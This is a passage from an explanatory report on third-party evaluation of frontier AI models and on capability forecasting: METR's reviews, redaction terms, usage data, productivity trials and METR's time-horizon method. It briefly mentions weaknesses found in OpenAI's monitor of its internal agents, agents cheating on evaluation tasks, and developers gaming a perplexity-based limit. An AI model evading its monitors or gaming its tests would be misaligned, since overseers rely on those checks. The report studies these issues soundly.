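METR had found other problems in the February report. In a May review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. For instance, Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as negative. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

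### How much an evaluator is free to say

The company's control over what METR could publish varied during 2026:

| METR's work | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over publication | What METR told readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October review of the misalignment section | The internal risk report | Could redact any part or veto publication | Anthropic made none |
| November review of the automated research section | The private risk report and internal data | Could redact non-public information | It described all the important ones |
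| November assessment of acceleration | Internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence is missing |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives the terms of the first review. The reviewers report that Anthropic's comments led only to minor changes and didn't alter their conclusions. Still, a veto is a serious weakness, because if a company can block a review and prevent the evaluator from mentioning it, the published reviews will be a biased sample, like the best four of 12 private test results. A right to redact does less damage when the evaluator can publish its main conclusion and tell readers whether the missing material matters.

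After assessing Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. But a company can also leave evidence out of its own report before any redaction. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and that METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to exclude it.

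In October 2026 METR published new principles for working with companies, including the right to disclose redactions. The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get access similar to employees'. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* ("Anthropic gives six people from the evaluator METR employee-level access"), reports that the six can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic also provides computers and office space, and it can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

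Closer access can make it harder for evaluators to stay independent. Anthropic lists independence among the qualities an evaluator needs, but evaluators who work in a company's offices depend on its cooperation every day. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises similar questions about independent oversight.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free access and tokens. It disclosed that one member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticizes redactions. That pressure is harder to manage than a single job offer because it affects the whole organization.

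Secrecy also limits review inside METR. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the developer but leaves few colleagues who could catch a mistake.

An evaluator's knowledge also becomes outdated. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, as it stood on July 21 and earlier. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected the live system, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR hasn't verified this.

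### Government evaluators

Governments can build tests around information that no company would share with a nonprofit. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones, using both public and private tests. CAISI ran DeepSeek's published weights on its own machines, so it could keep the private tests from the company. Testing an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic requires that company's cooperation.

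The public may now learn less from this work. Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites reports that CAISI was told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Tech Policy Press's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* calls this censorship of a civilian agency whose work is meant to be public.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency are in charge of developing it, according to *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives August 1 as the deadline for both the process and a voluntary framework for government access to models before release.

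A classified test could use real, unpatched weaknesses in important systems, which would be irresponsible to include in a public benchmark. It could therefore cover some of the hardest and most important cyber tasks. But outsiders couldn't check the answers or see whether the tasks were realistic, and forecasters couldn't use the scores unless the government released them. Publishing the number of tasks and a broad range of success rates would help, though even a success rate might be sensitive if attackers could use it to choose a model.

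The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models before release, but it relies on developers to cooperate. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. On December 3 a minister nonetheless told Parliament in a written answer that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models" before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). The answer doesn't name the models. A public list of the models each developer submitted or withheld would show how complete the testing is without revealing any tasks.

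California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most advanced models, signatories give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries when needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. Neither SB 53 nor the code requires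 developers to publish their test tasks or all the evidence an evaluator sees.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check part of METR's argument about speed. Mowshowitz reproduces a chart that includes Anthropic's internal models, so readers can fit their own trend lines. The internal models make it much less plausible that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying rate hadn't changed, which one could argue from the released models alone. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. But outsiders can't rerun the private benchmarks or test the unreleased models to confirm their scores.

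Future releases will provide another check. In six months, Anthropic's best score would rise by about 7 points at the earlier rate of 13.6 points a year, or by about 13 at 1.9 times that rate. Epoch AI's public index has a slightly different scale, but its uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro is about 7 points wide. The 6-point difference would therefore be hard to detect after six months and fairly clear after a year. A delay in releasing models would postpone the check.

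No comparable check exists for the claim that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, because future scores won't show why models improved. A second evaluator could examine the same private evidence and write down its own estimate before seeing METR's. If the two estimates differed widely, readers would know how much the answer depends on judgment, even without seeing the evidence.

METR could also publish a cryptographic commitment to the unredacted assessment now, then release the text once it would no longer help competitors. Readers could then confirm that nobody had changed it. Anthropic would have to agree to a release date, but a delay of a year or two might remove much of the commercial risk.

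A bank could adopt similar terms for its merger models. The evaluator would choose deals from the bank's full internal list, including those that fell through before being announced, and publish the number of deals, the number of failures and the reasons for them. The bank could redact anything that identified a client, and the evaluator could say whether the redactions affected its conclusions. This would address the problem of missing deals if the evaluator could search the bank's records itself rather than rely on a list the bank had prepared.

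## Evidence that does not require sharing tasks

A bank that turns away every evaluator may still use AI on its deals, and the developer's servers then process the work. Developers can publish summaries of such records without releasing anyone's files. Anthropic does this with a tool named Clio, which it described in a 2024 paper:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short description of it, leaving out names and other identifying details.
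2. Software groups similar descriptions together.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each group, again without private details.
4. Clio discards groups that come from too few users, and a model checks the remaining summaries for anything that could identify someone.

An analyst at Anthropic might therefore learn that 0.1% of conversations were about modeling corporate acquisitions, but not which companies were involved.

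The Anthropic Economic Index uses these methods to track AI at work. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reports that for the first edition, Anthropic took about a million conversations from a seven-day period and kept only those about work. It now samples every day. Anthropic (2026) explained in January that it also has Claude answer set questions about anonymized transcripts, such as how complex the task was and whether Claude succeeded.

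### Time savings estimated from transcripts

Claude also estimates how long each task would have taken with and without AI. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says* reports that, in an analysis of 100,000 conversations, tasks that would take a person about 90 minutes went roughly 80% faster with Claude, which works out to about 18 minutes.

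Both times are guesses by Claude, the model being evaluated, and the transcripts omit any work the user did after the conversation. If the user then spent 30 minutes checking and correcting the result, the task took 48 minutes and the saving was 47%. The success rates have a similar weakness. *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026) reports that Claude completed 66% of college-level tasks successfully, but Claude judged success from the conversation alone. If a banker accepted an unrealistic savings estimate and said thank you, the transcript would look like a success.

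The records also reflect users' skill. PPC Land reports that people who have used Claude for at least six months succeed more often than newer users, even on the same type of task with the same model. Success rates could therefore rise even if the model doesn't improve.

### What people don't bring to the model

People mostly use a model for work they expect it can do. In the selection formula from earlier, the chance that an owner shares a task becomes the chance that someone tries it with AI. That chance is probably higher for tasks the model does well, so success rates in usage records will overstate its ability on work as a whole.

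In a survey of Claude users that Anthropic (2026) published in June, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Many respondents said AI lacks judgment and management ability. They may be right, but usage records can't confirm it, because people rarely try to delegate that work.

Scientists show a milder version of the same pattern. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of their Claude sessions and an estimated 27.6% of their working time. Yet they considered generating ideas and gathering data more important to their results. Claude may be better at data analysis, or data analysis may be easier to hand over.

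Usage also depends on the product. Writing a blog post typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Claude's chat or Cowork products, but only one prompt in Claude Code. Users give even the same model more freedom in Claude Code. A rise in delegation may therefore be weak evidence that the model improved, since it could also follow a change in software or a bank's decision to lift a ban on uploading client files.

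The sample leaves out much of the work this report is about. The 100,000 conversations came from Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans, according to AI Native Landscape's *Anthropic's Economic Index*, while a bank would normally use a business account. Other parts of the index do include traffic from companies that connect their own software to Claude. But computing jobs make up about 4% of US employment and roughly 30% of Claude usage, so even a perfect summary of the records would not represent the workforce as a whole.

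*How are AI agents used?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, draws on about 177,000 tools that programmers had published for AI agents, rather than on private conversations. These tools include software that lets an agent search a database or send an email, and about two-thirds were for software development. Over 16 months, the share of use going to tools that change something, rather than just read or analyze data, rose from 27% to 65%. This is good evidence that people are giving agents more power to act. But it doesn't show how often the agents succeed, and a public collection would never include private tools such as a bank's connection to its own deal files.

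### Timing people at work

An experiment can measure whether AI helps with real tasks without anyone sharing the tasks. METR showed how in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks they already needed to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. For those, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

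The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had reduced it by 20%.

The models in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown is almost no evidence about current ones. The gap between belief and measurement is still relevant, because much of the newer evidence consists of people's estimates of their own speed-up, including the Anthropic staff polls that METR treated as very weak. The design would also suit the bank, because METR needed only the result of each random draw and the hours worked, and a bank could supply both without revealing a client.

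METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In its February 2026 update, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, the estimates had moved toward a speed-up. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

METR didn't trust these numbers, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI.

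Suppose a programmer has 20 two-hour jobs. AI would halve the time for ten of them and make no difference to the rest, saving 25% overall. If the programmer submits all ten jobs that AI doesn't help with but only two of the others, the trial will measure a saving of about 8%. The random assignment is still fair, but the submitted jobs don't represent the programmer's work. The bias also grows as AI improves, since people become less willing to work without it, so later trials could show little progress while the true benefit was rising fast.

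Company trials have usually been larger but cruder. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues) combined experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer that randomly offered an early coding assistant to some of 4,867 programmers. Those who used it completed about 26% more tasks. An employer can limit refusals by controlling who gets the software, but counting completed tasks can't show whether people did harder work or split it into smaller pieces.

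More recent evidence from firms mostly lacks a control group. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. It also reports that individual employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools. Comparing each employee's output with their own earlier output rules out the possibility that the best workers adopted the tools first. But employees may have adopted the tools when they had more to do, or other changes at the company may have raised output at the same time. Six agent hours are also not worth six employee hours. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their agents wrote.

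Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described reduced hiring but few layoffs. Such interviews can explain why a company did or didn't hand a job to AI, but they can't measure a success rate, and the sample didn't include companies that had given up on Claude.

A better trial today would probably compare two AI systems. The bank could randomly assign each deal to this year's model or last year's, so no one would have to work without AI. The trial would measure progress between the two models, which is what forecasters mostly want to know, but not the total benefit of using AI.

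### Projects that companies choose to describe

Some companies publish accounts of very large jobs that AI agents have done for them. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how his team moved Bun, the program he created for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The team converted about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. That is nearly 50,000 lines a day, far more than a person could write or read.

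GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) from the newsletter Engineer's Codex. One engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work. The engineer said the AI cost about $120,000 and thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

Both projects are much larger than anything in the benchmarks described so far, and the companies had to deal with the consequences. The projects are strong evidence that agents can complete this kind of work with little supervision. But a rewrite is unusually well specified for its size, because the old program shows what the new one should do in almost every case and engineers can run the same tests on both. The bank's analyst, by contrast, has no earlier, correct merger model to compare against.

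These accounts can't show how often such projects succeed, because companies rarely publish their failures. Suppose 100 companies attempt a rewrite and 20 succeed. If 10 of the successful companies and 2 of the others publish accounts, 10 of the 12 accounts (83%) will describe a success. Commercial interests probably make the imbalance worse, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and GitHub sells Copilot.

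The estimate of a year or two is also uncertain, because nobody did the rewrite by hand for comparison and METR's programmers misjudged much smaller jobs. But an error as large as theirs wouldn't change the conclusion, since the project would still have saved a lot of time even if a team could have done the rewrite in eight months.

A registry of large AI projects would be more informative than further success stories. Companies could record each project's size and purpose before it started, and report later whether they had used the result. Failures would then be visible too, which is why medical researchers register trials. Competitors would learn that a company was rewriting something, but they wouldn't see any code.

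### Problems that nobody has solved

The open-problems part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of unsolved mathematical problems, so it has no answers that could leak. Unlike with the original FrontierMath, it therefore doesn't matter who paid for the problems or who can see them. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved one of them, about networks called hypergraphs.

First Proof, a test by 11 mathematicians, came close to this. In February 2026 they published ten questions from their own research, having already answered each with a proof of about five pages or less. They encrypted the proofs and released the key about a week later. OpenAI judged at least five of its internal model's answers likely to be correct. Because the mathematicians' proofs already existed, they could leak, and a sketch of one was already on its author's website.

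Even a problem listed as open may have a forgotten solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found existing papers that the list's curator didn't know about. Finding solutions in the literature is useful, but it is a different skill from solving open problems.

The largest test of this kind came a year later, on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which works on such proofs.

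Open problems avoid the mutual privacy problem because the test is public and the developer reveals only the answers. Anyone can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it.

For OpenAI's results, unlike the software projects, we also know how many problems the model attempted. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that it was given about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. This rate is hard to interpret as a general level of ability, because problems get onto such lists when people fail to solve them, and some have had far more attention than others. More attempts would presumably also have solved more. But a developer could show progress by running each new model on the same list until no unsolved problems remained, provided it published the list first and counted every problem.

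### How far mathematics speaks for company work

The October results show that models can sustain long, original chains of reasoning. If AI can't build a bank's merger model, the weeks of thought the work takes are probably not the reason.

Unlike much professional work, a mathematical problem comes with the information needed to solve it, and whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on a senior professional's opinion. Developers can also reward a model automatically for correct answers and train it on millions of attempts. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose answers are harder to check.

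The fourth measure showed no acceleration, even though it also involves writing code that a computer can score. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers haven't focused on in training. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for it, so they could have missed a change. If the difference is real, ability may not carry over fully even between closely related kinds of technical work.

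METR's November tests support the same conclusion. Weeks after OpenAI posted its proofs, METR's researchers found that none of the AI evaluations that models designed were useful. Mathematical results are therefore better evidence of how models would perform on company tasks with a complete statement and a reliable check, such as proving that a chip design meets its specification, than on tasks such as estimating what two companies would save by merging.

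### A measure without tasks

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers compare their models by how well they predict text. The usual measure is perplexity, or its logarithm. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate." The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Only the probability it gave to "chocolate" counts. The same calculation for every token in a text gives:

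Log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A probability of 50% for "chocolate" contributes 0.69 to the sum, and a probability of 10% contributes 2.30, so lower values are better.

OpenAI published scores for 13 of its models on proprietary text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Lowering the score from 0.99 to 0.76 raises the typical probability (geometric mean) that a model assigns to the correct token from 37% to 47%.

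In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from this kind of prediction, and that other techniques mainly harness it. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within each one until they understand their models' behavior and can monitor it well enough. In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be.

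Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the scores fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Outsiders couldn't have seen this from benchmarks, because benchmark results combine improvements in prediction with the effects of everything else a developer does to a model.

### What perplexity leaves out

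Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. It doesn't reflect the gains from later reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve problems and use tools, and it doesn't fall when a model reasons for longer before answering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Perplexity alone would therefore have missed nearly all of the progress between those models.

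To estimate how much progress perplexity misses, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The formula predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. If the same holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov doesn't assume, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

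Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls the measure an excellent research tool but describes three drawbacks to using it as a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, developers could easily game it, and it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. The third would also undermine Ivanov's estimate, since developers would put more effort into methods that the limit doesn't restrict.

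A developer could easily game perplexity by making a model worse at prediction without making it less useful. In Ivanov's example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, however capable the model is. This matters if a limit is based on perplexity, because developers would then want a high number. A developer that wanted to look advanced would want a low number, and could train on text resembling the test.

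A more accurate model can also have a worse score when nobody has manipulated it. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity favors a more confident model only if that model is also sufficiently more accurate. Suppose one model answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 70%, for a log-perplexity of 0.61. A second model answers 80% correctly but always gives its answer a probability of 99%, for a log-perplexity of 0.93. Lower is better, so perplexity favors the less accurate model.

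Scores from different developers aren't directly comparable, because their models divide text into tokens differently. If one model splits a passage into 250 tokens and averages 1.0 per token, its total is 250. Another model that splits the same passage into 200 tokens and averages 1.2 has a total of 240, which is better because lower scores are better, although its average looks worse. Dividing the total by the number of characters solves this, as long as every developer uses the same text. OpenAI's text is private, so Anthropic can't run its models on it.

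### Private text as the test

A bank could use its own files in the same way. It would need only documents that no model had trained on, without written requests, answer keys or expert graders. It could also sample the documents at random from everything it wrote in a year, including files on deals that collapsed. That would remove most of the selection bias that comes from choosing which tasks to prepare.

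The calculation would suit a secure enclave much better than the merger task would. The model reads each document once and uses no tools, so the enclave needs no outside connection and outputs only a single number. The developer would have to supply the version of the model from before reinforcement learning, which it normally doesn't sell. Several banks could run the same models and publish the scores by type of document.

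Interpreting the log-perplexity would be harder. Suppose a report to the buyer's board has 20,000 tokens, of which 50 give the savings estimate and the main reasons for it. If a new model assigned each of those 50 tokens a probability of 50% instead of 10%, the report's log-perplexity would fall by only 0.004, one-twentieth of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Predicting the bank's standard legal wording slightly better could easily lower it more.

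The bank could instead give the model the contracts and plant records first, then score only those 50 tokens, whose log-perplexity would fall from 2.30 to 0.69. But someone would have to find the important passages in each report, which brings back some of the work of preparing tasks. The score would also depend on predicting what the bank wrote, so if the bank's estimates were habitually too optimistic, a model that had learned the same optimism would beat one that got the savings right.

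## How the missing tasks affect forecasts

Banks have little reason to publish their own test results, so forecasters who want to know when AI could build a merger model extrapolate from results on public tasks, most often METR's time horizon.

### From task results to a date

METR times skilled people on each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts. It then gives an AI agent six attempts at every task and checks the runs for cheating, as METR explains on its time-horizon page. The last step is to fit a curve for each model:

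ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). A model with α = 6.74 and β = 0.6 has a horizon of about 2,400 minutes, or 40 hours. Its 80% horizon is about 8 hours.

Both horizons come from the same two numbers, so the 80% figure isn't independent evidence. METR (2026) noted in January that improving on very hard tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve.

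At a model's 50% horizon, its success rate can also vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a firm's private tasks mostly resemble the ones it always failed, GPT-5's horizon at that firm would be much shorter.

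To make a forecast, an analyst plots the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives a doubling time D. Getting from today's horizon H₀ to a target H then takes:

Months = D × log₂(H / H₀)

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, going from 40 hours to 160 hours (about a month of work) takes two doublings, or 7.2 months. Errors in today's horizon move this date less when progress is faster. If the horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the date would move by 12 months, compared with 23 months at METR's original doubling time of 7 months.

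Errors in the doubling time matter more for distant targets. Going from a time horizon of 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings. That would take 20 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and 28 months if each takes 5 months. The doubling time also depends on which tasks and models an analyst includes. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the change, then put growth at ten times a year, compared with METR's old estimate of about 3.3 times.

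The January tasks soon affected published forecasts. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) revised the dates of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. One milestone is when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because of METR's new task set. He had also lowered the 80% horizon he thought the milestone required, from three years of work to one. In a simple extrapolation at 4 months per doubling, lowering the required horizon alone brings the date forward by about six months.

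By August the group was less confident in the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear which time horizon would be enough for the milestone, or whether any finite one would be. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, which makes the forecast depend more on private evidence.

The straight line is an assumption too. Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable curves to METR's data. All four fit the existing data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. For example, if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the 2,000-hour target is 16 months away instead of 20. If each takes 10% longer, it is 26 months away.

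### Filling gaps with a capability index

In August, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the models without a measured time horizon. Forecasters can estimate the missing values from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses models tested on more than one benchmark to put the benchmarks on a single scale.

Epoch AI reports that the index was highly correlated with the logarithm of METR's time horizon before METR's older tasks became saturated. An analyst can fit a line to this relationship and use it to convert an index score into hours. If the index rises by 15 points in a year while the horizon grows tenfold, each point corresponds to 0.22 doublings of the horizon, so an error of 3 points changes the converted horizon by a factor of about 1.6. For the newest models, the conversion also assumes that the old relationship still holds for horizons too long for METR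 to measure reliably.

A bank could place its private test on this scale without revealing any tasks. It would need to publish scores for several models that also have public benchmark scores, and the fit would estimate the test's difficulty and slope. If newer models kept scoring below the fitted curve on the bank's test, forecasters would know that the public index was missing something the test measures.

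### METR's November update

METR's older task collection couldn't give reliable horizons above 16 hours. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update that added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report from The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about one work week and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. METR's earlier chart showed it doubling about every four months, so the longer tasks haven't revealed a slowdown.

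METR relies on estimated human times for the longest tasks. It did the same for some tasks in the older collection, using either an expert's estimate or the time someone had taken during quality checks.

Such estimates can bias the trend as well as the level. Suppose experts guess twice the true time for week-long tasks, but the times for the shorter tasks that determined last year's horizons are accurate. The horizon would then appear to double one more time during the year than it really did, so a true doubling time of 5.1 months would look like 3.6 months. If experts guess too low, progress is faster than it appears.

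METR also included tasks in which success depends on judgment. As described earlier, its staff found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful. But Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year ago. The bar must be set lower than what METR's researchers would find useful, but the ratings still show that models are improving at this kind of work.

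Slow feedback may explain much of the difference between this work and coding. It might take months to learn whether a new research direction was a good choice, and a bank may wait years to find out how much a merger saved. Developers can't easily train models on results that arrive this late.

Researchers can't calculate a doubling time from ratings such as "borderline". Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The update is good evidence that models do worse where judgment matters, but it can't show whether they are also improving more slowly there.

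### Ten times longer is not always ten times harder

A straight line on METR's chart treats every doubling of human time as an equal step in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's earlier data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), with the same shape for every model, to estimate from the data how much harder tasks become for AI as they take people longer.

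The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so tasks that take people 25 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 3 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one requires a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian fitted their curves on some groups of tasks and predicted results on others. Their versions were more accurate than a standard METR-style fit on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The methods gave nearly the same curves for the strongest models. The finding therefore changes estimates of past AI progress more than estimates of what recent models can do.

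For forecasts, the shape of the curve beyond METR's data matters more. METR's longest tasks took people up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship between length and difficulty must stay the same for longer tasks. Suppose AI ability keeps rising at its current rate, but each doubling of task length beyond a week adds twice as much difficulty as before. AI would then take about 14 months to reach month-long tasks, instead of 7. If each doubling added half as much difficulty, it would take less than 4 months.

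Human time is a poor guide to difficulty in some kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study by Mertens and colleagues, who found only a weak link between human time and AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. When the link is weak, β is small and the horizon becomes unstable. Raising a model's success rate from 45% to 55% at every length would multiply its horizon by about 1.6 if β were 0.6, but by 16 if β were 0.1.

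If the same is true of banking tasks, the bank should report success rates by type of task instead of a time horizon. A model might handle a long but routine contract review and fail at a ten-minute decision about whether a savings estimate is believable.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' fitted abilities without converting them to hours. After rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's original chart (R² = 0.996), so METR's trend may be a good record of rising ability on its tasks even where the hours are misleading. But Nguyen and Fithian set aside the question of whether those tasks represent real work, so their better fit doesn't correct for missing tasks.

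### How wrong the human times could be

METR had about four attempts per task and no valid human timing for 29% of tasks, but its standard analysis treats each time as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis treating the times as uncertain.

Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a change of that size moves a forecast date by a little over four months.

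METR estimates how long a task takes by averaging only successful human attempts. This leaves out people who might have needed much longer, so tasks look shorter than they are for a typical person. Counting the failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%.

The trend is stable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the slope. ErnestScribbler identifies one error that could change the slope but lacked the data to test for it. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, whose fast times would make the hardest tasks look too short. That would lower the horizons of the newest models most, so real progress would be faster than METR's chart shows.

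This reanalysis covers errors in timing the tasks METR has. It does not rule out errors from tasks METR never obtained, because their absence could affect results for newer models more than for older ones.

### Forecasts that rely on redacted evidence

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened the AI Futures Project's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10. Their main new evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which implies a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times. They calculated that this is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

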